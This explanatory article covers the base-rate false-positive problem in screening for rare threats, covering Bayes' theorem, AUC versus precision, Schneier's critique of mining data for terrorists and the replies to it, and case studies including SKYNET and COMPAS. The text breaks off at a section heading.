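# The base-rate false-positive problem in AI screening for rare threats

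## Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm

The base-rate false-positive problem arises when someone searches a large population for something very rare. Even a detector with a low error rate will raise mostly false alarms, because there are so many more harmless cases than real ones that the small fraction it wrongly flags still outnumbers the real ones. Doctors meet the problem when they screen healthy people for rare diseases, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier used it in a 2006 essay to argue against mining data to find terrorists.

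Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 people in a city are threats. A screening system examines everyone, catching 99% of the threats and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless people | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are threats, so about 1% of the alarms are correct.

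The **base rate** is the share of screened people who are threats, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. **Sensitivity** is the share of threats that the screen flags (99%). The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless people that the screen flags (1%). **Precision**, which medical writers usually call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are threats (0.98%). The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which is 99% in this city. The first is a fraction of all harmless people, and the second is a fraction of all flagged people.

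The **likelihood ratio** is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it measures how many times more likely a threat is to be flagged than a harmless person. Here it is 99, which is very good by most standards. A flag raises the probability that a resident is a threat from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 102, which is still low because threats are so rare to begin with.

### How strong a detector has to be

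The general rule follows from the same count. Take N people, a base rate b, a sensitivity s and a false positive rate f. The screen flags N × b × s threats and N × (1 − b) × f harmless people. Divide the first number by the second, and N drops out:

odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × s/f = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

"Odds" here means the number of threats per harmless person. The calculation uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In the city, the odds are 1 to 9,999 before the flag. The flag multiplies them by 99, which makes them 1 to 101.

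A detector's likelihood ratio stays mostly the same from one population to another, but the odds before a flag depend on who is being screened. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* gives the example of a prenatal test for chromosomal abnormalities, which affect about 1 pregnancy in 1,000 when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. The test has a precision of 2% in the younger group and 34% in the older. A likelihood ratio of about 19 accounts for both figures, so the difference in base rates is enough to explain the gap. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that this is also why doctors usually test people who already have symptoms. A patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever comes from a group in which the disease is far more common. However, if the harmless members of the narrower group look more like real cases than the general public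 does, the false positive rate rises and some of the gain is lost.

Turned around, the formula gives the strength a detector needs. A precision of a corresponds to odds of a/(1 − a), so to reach it at base rate b the likelihood ratio must be at least

a/(1 − a) × (1 − b)/b

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, proves this bound in the course of a critique of tools that predict violent re-arrest, and notes that it applies equally to a regression, a neural network or a human judge. The requirement grows almost in proportion to rarity:

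| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 | 9,999 | 89,991 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 111,111 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 |

If one person in a hundred is a threat, half the alarms from a screen with a likelihood ratio of 99 are correct. The city's screen would need a likelihood ratio about a hundred times higher to do as well.

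Nearly all the improvement has to come from a lower false positive rate, because sensitivity is already 99% and cannot exceed 100%. If the city's screen caught every threat, it would flag 100 instead of 99, and precision would rise only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the number of harmless people flagged from 9,999 to about 100, making an alarm roughly as likely to be true as false.

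Most detectors give each person or item a score and flag those that score above a **threshold**. An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but the detector will then miss more threats. Suppose a higher threshold in the city flags 50 of the 100 threats and 50 harmless people. Precision is now 50%, but half the threats go undetected. Some detectors may not have such a setting, because the most suspicious-looking harmless people may score as high as any real threat.

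Recalibrating a detector does not make it better at separating threats from harmless people. Developers often recalibrate by adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 20% of the people with a stated risk of 20% turn out to be real cases. Pollanen shows that if the adjustment keeps people in the same order, the likelihood ratio at the corresponding threshold does not change, because the same people are still above it. Recalibration is still useful because it can make the stated risks more accurate.

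### The fallacy, the problem and the word "accuracy"

The base-rate fallacy is the error of focusing on how good the evidence is and forgetting how rare the thing was to begin with. The standard laboratory example is a taxi puzzle, which Bar-Hillel (1977) used as a starting point in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run at night. A witness says it was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green? The odds before the testimony are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds afterwards are 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. The typical answer is 80%. Exactly 80% was the answer given by 36% of Bar-Hillel's subjects, and only about one in ten came near 41%.

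The error does not seem to come from misreading the puzzle. Bar-Hillel describes an earlier experiment in which subjects chose among written arguments, one of which correctly explained why both the cab numbers and the witness mattered. Half of them still chose the argument that only the witness mattered. She argues that people ignore base rates because base rates feel irrelevant to the case at hand, and that they will use a base rate when they can see it as a cause of the outcome.

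The false-positive problem remains even when everyone does the calculation correctly. Working out the numbers cures the base-rate fallacy, though training alone may not, since even trained statisticians seem to fall into it when they rely on intuition, as Bar-Hillel notes. But an officer in the imaginary city who knows that 99% of the flagged names belong to harmless people still has 10,098 names and no way of telling which 99 matter. The calculation may stop the officer from treating every flagged person as guilty, which is a real benefit, but it does not shorten the list. So a screening programme does not necessarily fail because its managers misunderstand Bayes' theorem, and teaching them the theorem would not be enough to make the programme work.

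The word "accuracy" also causes a good deal of confusion. Technically, it means the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly. The city's screen gets 990,000 people out of 1,000,000 right, so its accuracy is 99%. A screen that never flags anybody is useless, but it gets 999,900 right, for an accuracy of 99.99%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the rarer the event, the easier it is to beat a real model's accuracy by declaring everyone low-risk. Precision can also fall while accuracy stays the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) give an example with twenty items in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. When ten are positive and ten negative, their classifier has an accuracy, a sensitivity and a precision of 60%. With five positive and fifteen negative,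 accuracy and sensitivity are still 60%, but precision is 33%. In advertising and news reports, "99% accurate" may refer to accuracy in the technical sense, to sensitivity, or to the share of harmless people correctly left alone. Without a base rate, none of these gives the chance that an alarm is true.

Psychologists recognized this problem first. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, warned people who make and use diagnostic tests not to judge them by hit rate alone. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, gave experimental evidence that people pay little attention to prior probabilities when making predictions. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived the probability of disease at which a doctor should stop testing and treat.

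### Why a good ranking score does not reveal precision

Reports on AI detectors often give a single figure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It does not take the base rate into account. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half the population are real cases and about 10% when 3% are.

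Even a detector with a much higher AUC can still rank many harmless people above a real threat. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUC equals 1 minus the share of harmless people who score above a real threat, averaged over all real threats. In the city, an AUC of 0.99 therefore means that, on average, 1% of the harmless population, or 9,999 people, score above a real threat.

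But the AUC is an average, and two very different screens can both have an AUC of 0.99. In the first, 9,999 harmless people outrank every threat, so any list long enough to include a threat is about 99% false alarms. In the second, 50 of the threats outrank every harmless person and the other 50 rank below the top 2% of harmless people, so the top 50 names are all real threats. An operator who could accept catching half the threats would find the second screen excellent and the first hopeless.

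Statisticians disagree about what to report instead. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall). So does *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015), a study of software that predicts new connections in networks. Possible connections vastly outnumber real ones there, so a model with an AUC of 0.99 can have very low precision even at its best threshold. Van Calster and colleagues reply that there are no grounds to call AUC misleading, since it is only meant to measure ranking. McDermott and colleagues add that the area under the precision-recall curve is not generally better for rare events, and that choosing models by it can favour subgroups in which the event is more common. The dispute is mostly about how to compare models before anyone has decided what they will be used for. Someone about to deploy a particular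 screen needs an estimate of the base rate and the screen's sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold it will use, which the area under a curve does not provide.

### When a mostly false alarm is worth acting on

Low precision does not by itself make an alarm useless. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, B the benefit of acting on a true one and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting pays when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

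p/(1 − p) > C/B

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the odds that it is true exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, apply this rule in reverse to infer people's values from their behaviour. A doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade cancer is above 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Reasonable people will set this ratio differently. For one decision about ovarian surgery, Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians' thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which means accepting anywhere from 19 needless operations per justified one to 1.5.

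When responding takes little effort and the danger is grave, a very large share of false alarms is tolerable. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this rule to explain why evolved defences such as panic are triggered so easily. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and failing to flee from a lion does harm equal to losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%, even though 99 out of 100 noises at that level of risk are harmless.

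Real fire alarms show how much the right response depends on circumstances. According to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*, fewer than 1% of the calls from automatic alarms in non-residential buildings turn out to be fires, which is about the precision of the imaginary city's screen. Between 7 am and 8.30 pm, the brigade does not attend automatic alarms unless somebody rings to confirm a fire, with exceptions for homes, hospitals, care homes, schools and prisons, among others. The exceptions make sense under the rule because people in many of these places may be asleep or unable to get out quickly, so responding to a true alarm there does more good. The general policy also makes sense, because a crew sent to an empty office is not available for a real fire. A false alarm therefore does more harm when the same people have more other alarms to answer.

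In the city, the odds that a flagged person is a threat are 1 to 101, so acting on a flag is justified only if the benefit of a true alarm is more than 101 times the harm of a false one. If acting means spending ten minutes on a file, one employee can review the whole list in about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work. The list includes 99 real threats, so the review seems worthwhile if the employee can tell them apart from the others using the files. If acting means an arrest, the police lock up 9,999 innocent people to catch the same 99. The formula also leaves out who is harmed by a false alarm. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast disturbs the household it protects, whereas a person wrongly arrested is harmed for everyone else's safety. That is a reason to demand better odds than a comparison of total harms and benefits would require.

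## Schneier's argument against mining data for terrorists, and the replies

In November 2002 the press revealed Total Information Awareness, a Defense Department programme meant to collect as much data as possible about everyone and search it for signs of terrorist plots. Congress cut off its funding in September 2003, but the National Journal later reported that the work had continued under another name. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) had an eavesdropping programme whose computers produced thousands of tips a month.

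Schneier attacked the idea behind both programmes on 9 March 2006, in an essay that ran in Wired as *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* and on Schneier's own site as *Data Mining for Terrorists*. Data mining here means searching large sets of records for patterns that predict something. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Terrorist plots are very rare.
2. They have no well-defined profile, so a system that catches most of them will also flag a great deal of harmless behaviour.
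3. False alarms are costly, because they use up investigators' time and intrude on innocent people's liberty.
4. Therefore even a very accurate system would be useless.

Schneier does not object to data mining in general, and cites credit card fraud detection as a success. About 1% of the 900 million cards in the United States were stolen and misused each year. Many thieves buy the same kinds of things, such as luxury goods and items they can easily resell. A false alarm leads only to a phone call to the cardholder, and the system pays for itself even if it misses many thefts. At a base rate of 1%, if a screen caught 99.9% of the stolen cards and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about half of the cards it flagged would be stolen.

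### Counting events and counting people

Schneier assumes the same error rates for the terrorism screen, though he calls them unrealistically good. He supposes that it examines a trillion events a year (emails, phone calls, purchases, website visits), or about ten per American per day, and that ten of the trillion are real plots. A 1 per cent false positive rate would then produce 10 billion false alarms a year, or a billion for each plot and 27 million a day. Lowering the rate to one in a million would still leave about 2,750 false alarms a day, and the system would then miss some of the plots.

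This screen has a likelihood ratio of about 100. Since the odds before a flag are 1 to 100 billion, for one alarm in a hundred to be true the ratio would have to be

1/99 × 100,000,000,000 ≈ 1,010,000,000

or about a billion. That requires a false positive rate of roughly one in a billion, which seems far beyond any test of human behaviour.

However, counting events makes the problem look worse than it is. A real plot involves many calls, purchases and journeys, so the system has more than one chance to detect it. The 10 billion false alarms would also be spread over 300 million people, about 33 each, and no police force would investigate the same person 33 separate times. In comments under the essay, two readers similarly complained that the comparison with fraud was unfair because Schneier had counted cards for fraud but events for terrorism.

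Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, counted people instead. Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, was defending data mining in testimony to the US Senate. If 3,000 of 300 million Americans are terrorists and a screen is 99.9% accurate, it flags 2,997 terrorists and 299,997 innocent people. Schneier had already endorsed a similar calculation in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, published in July 2006. It was by Floyd Rudmin, a professor in Norway, who assumed 1,000 terrorists and tried several error rates.

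| Calculation | Unit | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier | events | 1 in 100 billion | 99.9% | 1% | 1 billion |
| Taipale | people | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Rudmin, first case | people | 1 in 300,000 | 40% | 0.01% | 75 |
| Rudmin, best case | people | 1 in 300,000 | 90% | 0.001% | 3.3 |

Taipale's result is ten million times better than Schneier's. A higher base rate accounts for a factor of a million, and a lower false positive rate for a factor of ten. Rudmin's figures look better still only because Rudmin assumed even fewer errors.

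Rudmin nevertheless called the best case useless, arguing that a precision of 23% is worse than a coin flip. Readers quickly spotted the mistake. If the NSA picked residents by flipping coins, one in 300,000 of those picked would be a terrorist, so a list that is 23% terrorists is about 70,000 times more precise.

But assuming a low false positive rate for people does not show that a system can achieve it. Each person produces thousands of events a year, and at Schneier's 1% false positive rate for events, an innocent person would set off about 36 alarms a year. A system that judges people needs a rule for combining those events, and its error rate depends on that rule. Neither Taipale nor Rudmin derives an error rate from such a rule.

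### The missing profile

A detector usually learns what to look for from past examples, but there have been few terrorist attacks. Taipale replies that plotters must first do things that are much more common, such as stealing identities, moving money, setting up front businesses, acquiring weapons and watching targets. Analysts could model each activity separately and combine the results. That would supply the missing examples. But most identity thieves are not terrorists, so any one of these acts is weak evidence, and the method works only if the combination is rare among people who are not planning attacks.

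Links between people can be much better evidence. Taipale gives the example of a shared frequent-flyer number, which may mean nothing by itself but deserves investigation if one of the people sharing it is a known terrorist. One of the September 11 hijackers, Abdulaziz al-Omari, bought a ticket using the frequent-flyer number of another, Mohamed Atta.

That detail comes from Taipale's opponents, Jonas and Harper (2006), who use the hijackers' story in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* to argue that the government did not need to mine for patterns. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. US agencies already knew that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had ties to al-Qaeda. In late August 2001, the FBI gave a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism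 lead, 30 days to find al-Mihdhar. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. Jonas and Harper therefore favour "subject-based" analysis, which follows links outward from a known suspect, and reject "pattern-based" analysis, which looks for suspects by statistical resemblance.

Taipale calls this distinction overdrawn, because a computer has to search everyone's accounts to find who shares a number with a suspect. That is true and matters for privacy, but Jonas and Harper seem to be right about what is likely to work. Such a search does not need a statistical profile of a terrorist, and it looks for accomplices among a suspect's associates, where the base rate is far higher than in the general population.

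The critics also had the stronger case on evidence, since neither side could point to a clear success. At the Senate hearing, Senator Arlen Specter mentioned a Jordanian man whom border officers had turned away in 2003, partly because of a government screening system. Eighteen months later, officials said, his hand was found chained to the steering wheel of an exploded car bomb in Baghdad. In *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, Harper (2007) answered that the system might only have retrieved records about the man, without any pattern-matching. A Homeland Security official had said that the border officer doubted the man would comply with the terms of his visa, which suggests that the officer may have suspected him of planning to immigrate. Harper concluded that supporters of data mining still had to show that it could catch terrorists.

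### Screening in stages

Taipale accepts that a single screen of the whole population would produce mostly false alarms, but argues that nobody would build a real system that way. In staged screening, a cheap first check covers everyone and only the people it flags go on to a slower, more exact one. The odds then improve twice:

odds after both stages = odds before × s₁/f₁ × s₂/f₂

Here s₁ and f₁ are the sensitivity and false positive rate of the first stage. The second stage's rates, s₂ and f₂, must be measured on people the first stage has already flagged. They match its rates in the general population only if the two stages err independently. This means that a harmless person whom the first stage flags is no more likely than other harmless people to be flagged by the second, and a threat that the first stage catches is no easier than other threats for the second to catch.

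This condition matters a great deal. Suppose a second screen, also 99.9% accurate, checks the people flagged in Taipale's example. If its errors are independent, about 300 innocent people and 2,994 terrorists remain, and precision rises from 1% to 91%. Now suppose that half of the innocent people flagged the first time have some trait that makes the second screen flag them too. About 150,000 of them remain, and precision is only 2%. Any stage that relies on phone, travel or bank records may flag someone who often calls, visits and sends money to relatives in a war zone, so a second stage helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence.

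Each stage also misses some real threats. Three independent stages that each catch 80% will together catch only 51%. Taipale proposes to recover the missed ones by following links back from the terrorists that later stages identify. Harper calls this cheating, because in real life nobody knows which positives are true. That criticism is too harsh, since an investigation can sometimes confirm that a suspect is a terrorist. Harper's more serious worry is that if a link to a suspect is enough to make someone a suspect, the list could grow to include nearly everybody.

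Germany tried something like staged screening after the September 11 attacks, as the National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) recounts. The authorities collected data on about 8.3 million people. They first looked for Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived legally in Germany and came from one of 26 countries. This produced about 32,000 entries. They compared these with a list of some 4 million people who had relevant knowledge or access, such as pilots and employees of nuclear plants, and were left with 1,689 names. The police investigated these people for a year and found no terrorists.

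The list of 1,689 names was manageable, so the number of alarms was not the problem. There may have been nobody to find, but police did arrest seven suspected members of a terrorist cell in Hamburg, and none of them fitted the profile. Screening in stages can shorten a list without adding anyone the profile missed.

### A simulation of linked suspects

The technical case for a better design rests partly on a simulation by Jensen, Rattigan and Blau in *Information Awareness* (2003). They worked at the University of Massachusetts with funding from the defence research agency that ran Total Information Awareness, though they said they were neither defending nor attacking any particular system. They complained that critics assumed a crude system that judged each person in isolation, gave a yes-or-no answer and made a single pass through the data.

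Their main simulation has 1,000 groups of five people, the size of most of the September 11 hijacking teams. Two per cent of the groups consist entirely of terrorists, and the rest are entirely innocent. Each person starts four relationships, such as phone contacts, and each relationship has a 50% chance of staying within the group. A first pass gives everyone a suspicion score. Terrorists' scores and innocent people's scores each follow a bell curve, with the terrorists' average 1.5 standard deviations higher. A second pass replaces each person's score with the average of their own score and the scores of all their contacts.

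Averaging helps because an innocent person who scores high by chance mostly knows people with low scores, while a terrorist who scores low is linked to others with high scores. The second pass beat the first at every threshold, and the gain grew as more relationships were within groups. Another version collected relationship data only around the 2% of people with the highest first scores. It was less accurate but needed complete records on only about a tenth of the population.

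These results show that links can improve a weak detector, but not that the improved detector would be good enough. Jensen and colleagues say that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than 1 in 10,000 Americans, and their simulated base rate is 200 times that. The bell curves imply that a first pass set to catch half the terrorists would wrongly flag 6.7% of innocent people. About 13% of its alarms would be true at a base rate of 2%, but only about 1 in 1,300 would be true at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. For even 1% of alarms to be true at the lower rate, the second pass would have to cut the false positive rate more than thirteenfold while still catching half the terrorists.

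Jensen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method gains almost nothing against a terrorist who acts alone, and that plotters can avoid contacting one another. They also say that the simulation assumes the first pass errs independently on each member of a group. Real friends and relatives have a lot in common, so the first pass may wrongly flag all of them, and averaging their scores would then only confirm the mistake.

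The same point can count against the critics. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had warned that monthly screening with 99.9% accuracy could misidentify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues reply that this figure may be up to ten times too high, because the system would tend to flag the same people every month. Fewer people would then be misidentified, but repeating the screen would do little to clear those who were.

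### What a false alarm costs, and who checks it

Taipale responds to the premise about cost by arguing that a flag should lead only to a further look, never automatically to serious consequences. Courts have accepted low precision on similar grounds. In *United States v. Lopez* (1971), a federal court approved behavioural profiles for picking out possible hijackers to search, although only 6% of the people searched were armed.

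Whether an agency could check every alarm depends on how many there are. If each check took ten minutes, Schneier's 27 million alarms a day would require more than half a million full-time reviewers. The 2,750 a day at the lower false positive rate, which Schneier also presents as hopeless, would require fewer than 60. An intelligence agency could easily employ that many, if it had such a detector and if ten minutes were enough to recognise a plot.

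However, each of those reviewers would come across a real plot only about once in six years. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Reading files differs from scanning images, so the size of the effect here is uncertain. But a reviewer who has dismissed thousands of alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too, so the sensitivity of a human second stage depends partly on the precision of the first.

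People can also err in the opposite direction. The National Research Council warns that an inexperienced analyst may play it safe by accepting whatever the computer concludes. The second-stage review then becomes mostly a formality that removes few false alarms, and innocent people suffer as a result.

### Coincidences among many indicators

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) proves that a system can flag many innocent people even when it requires each person to match many weak signs at once. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 indicators, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular indicators is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the chance of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%, because there are so many different ways to collect 15. If the system flags everyone who matches at least 15, it will flag about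 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

The explanation is that an innocent person matches five indicators on average, and in a large population some people will have three times the average by luck. Pollanen shows that for a rule of this kind the population at which false alarms become nearly certain is roughly

√λ × exp(λ(c ln c − c + 1))

where λ is the average number of matches and c is the threshold divided by that average. The formula leaves out a constant factor. In the example, one false alarm is expected for every 4,400 people or so.

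Pollanen sets a very strict standard by calling a system unreliable once it is almost sure to flag at least one innocent person. The system's false positive rate of 0.0226% is lower than the one Taipale assumed. If it caught 90% of terrorists at Taipale's base rate, about 4% of its alarms would be true. Raising the threshold from 15 matching indicators to 20 would cut the false alarms in the city from 226 to fewer than one. Whether the system would still catch anyone depends on how many indicators real plotters match. The proof does not cover this, and nobody can know it without a profile.

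The result does support Schneier's remark that throwing more hay on the pile doesn't make the needle easier to find. If the agency doubles the number of indicators to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and the system flags about 8% of the city. Pollanen's calculation assumes that matches are independent. When they tend to occur together, as visits to neighbouring places do, false alarms are more common.

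### The National Research Council's verdict

The most thorough official review came from a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Its 2008 report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. The committee also found little evidence that anyone had properly evaluated the programmes then in use.

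The committee agreed with Schneier that terrorism is rare, and this premise holds even though counting events exaggerated its effect. On the missing profile, it made a distinction similar to Jonas and Harper's. It expected minimal benefits from pattern-based mining when there were no past examples and no known suspect to start from, because ordinary people do unusual things all the time. But it thought searches starting from a known person or event were certain to be very useful. It was also optimistic about screening baggage, where passengers constantly pack forbidden items by mistake and an inspector can open the bag to check the machine's result. So Schneier's premise about the missing profile holds for unfamiliar plots by unknown people, but not for every search that might help to prevent an attack.

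The premise about cost holds for alarms that send agents to someone's door, but the National Research Council pointed out that an algorithm too poor to identify terrorists could still save work by ruling out clearly harmless behaviour. Calling data mining "useless" therefore goes too far. Schneier's conclusion does hold for a system that picks suspects from the whole population by pattern alone. He himself recommended that human investigators decide whom to investigate and direct the computers accordingly.

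## Where the argument holds in surveillance and policing, and where it fails

Schneier and his critics argued mostly from invented error rates. Real error rates now exist for several kinds of surveillance and policing, and they imply precision ranging from under 1% to over 99%. The table compares an NSA program that looked for al-Qaeda's couriers, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of violence, software that predicts where crimes will happen, and London's live face recognition.

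| System | What it screens | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | What a flag leads to | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier detection | mobile phones in Pakistan | unknown | about 50% | 0.008% | disputed | 10%, if there were 1,000 couriers |
| Violence score | defendants awaiting trial | about 3% | 40% | 9% | possible detention | 12% |
| Crime forecasts | small areas, shift by shift | unknown | unknown | unknown | a patrol | under 0.5% |
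| Face recognition | passers-by | at least 1 in 1,700 | unknown | 0.0003% | a check by an officer | 99.5% |

### Couriers in phone records

The NSA's SKYNET program applied machine learning to Pakistani phone records. It looked for habits that might give away a courier, such as swapping SIM cards within one handset. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked describe a test on the records of 55 million phones. With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, one version of the software had a false positive rate of 0.18% and a better version 0.008%. The number of harmless phones flagged would be about

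55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000

for the first version, and

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400

for the second. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which nobody knows. If there were 1,000, the better version would flag 500 of them, and about 10% of its flags would be correct. Its likelihood ratio is 6,250, which is remarkably high for a test of behaviour, but half its flags would be correct only if Pakistan had some 8,800 couriers.

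The error rates are uncertain because the developers had only seven known couriers to train and test the software on. A sensitivity of 50% measured on seven people is compatible with a true figure below 20% or above 80%. One slide also labelled a high-scoring traveller, Ahmad Zaidan, as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who travels to meet militants probably leaves phone records much like a courier's. Researchers call harmless cases that closely resemble threats "hard negatives".

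How the NSA used the flags is disputed. Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued in Ars Technica in 2016 that the program might be killing thousands of innocent people, because the United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan. Martin Robbins challenged that claim in the Guardian two days later. The slides do not show that a high score was enough to put anyone on a strike list, and intelligence agencies value couriers mainly as people to follow. The dispute matters because a list of 4,900 phones, 500 of them belonging to couriers, could be excellent for choosing whom to investigate but indefensible for choosing whom to kill. Schneier, whom Ars Technica interviewed, compared the program with advertising, where a mistake means somebody sees an ad for the wrong car.

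### People who may commit violence

Courts in the United States use risk scores on more than a million defendants a year to help decide whom to release before trial. In most places, police re-arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before the case ends. Such re-arrests are far more common than terrorism, so a detector can be much less accurate and still be useful. At a base rate of 3%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of about 32 is right half the time, and the imaginary city's screen, with its ratio of 99, would be right three times out of four. But Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of only 2 to 6. Violent re-arrest is only moderately rare, so the main problem here is the weak evidence these tools provide.

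Pollanen's figures come from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, and from data that the news organisation ProPublica published on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among 4,743 people, the high-risk flag caught 39.6% of those whom police later re-arrested for violence, and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The definition of violence was broad enough to cover 17.3% of the defendants, so nearly half the flags were correct. Pollanen then applies the same ratio to lower base rates:

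| Base rate | 17.3% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 47% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Defendants detained per offence prevented | 2.1 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

The last row assumes that detention always prevents the offence. The whole projection also assumes that COMPAS is equally good at identifying the narrower group who commit violent felonies before trial. The Broward data cannot confirm this second assumption.

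Recalibrating the scores would leave the likelihood ratio unchanged, and raising the threshold would help little. Suppose a tool has an AUC of 0.70, slightly above the median of 0.68 that Pollanen cites for 19 instruments, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width. To reach a likelihood ratio of 32, the operator would have to set the threshold so high that the tool caught fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people who would go on to commit violence.

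At a precision of 12%, detaining everyone flagged is worthwhile only if preventing one violent felony outweighs more than seven needless detentions. US federal law sets a higher standard, "clear and convincing evidence" that a defendant is dangerous, which federal judges in one survey put at a probability of about 75%. At a 3% base rate, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 97 to meet that standard.

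One objection is that the recorded base rate may be too low. Judges detain the defendants who seem most dangerous, and nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. If the true base rate is higher, the required likelihood ratio is lower. Pollanen says this makes the analysis more conservative, but that is backwards, because a lower requirement is easier for the tools to meet.

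Pollanen's numerical reply is better. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang used the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges and found that releasing borderline detainees raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Even if the base rate doubled to 6%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time. The study does not cover defendants whom almost any judge would detain, but a score is unlikely to change those decisions.

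Pollanen also argues that heavy policing lowers the precision a tool can reach. Many tools count recorded warning signs such as earlier arrests, and people in heavily policed areas have more of these on record whether or not they are violent. In Pollanen's example, two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, and a tool counts ten yes-or-no markers. Violent people have the markers equally often in both groups. Among nonviolent people, each marker appears in 15% of the lightly policed group and 35% of the heavily policed one.

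| | Lightly policed | Heavily policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

Pollanen proves that if the markers are independent of one another, the best likelihood ratio from any such count is no higher in the heavily policed group, and the ratio at any given threshold is lower. At a fixed threshold, the gap between the two groups' false positive rates grows exponentially as the tool counts more markers. Violent people in heavily policed areas probably collect extra markers too, but in a variant of the example that allows for this, the gap in precision shrinks only from about sixfold to fivefold.

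The Broward data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). Pollanen does not claim that policing caused the difference, and the comparison omits precision, which the theorem concerns.

Pollanen acknowledges other limits. The data come from one county, and re-arrest figures depend on where police look. The argument concerns confident decisions about individuals, such as detention, and does not rule out using a score to decide who gets extra help. It is also much weaker for common outcomes. Between 20% and 30% of defendants are re-arrested for something, and at a base rate of 25%, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 4 would be right for 57% of the people it flagged.

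### Places where crimes may happen

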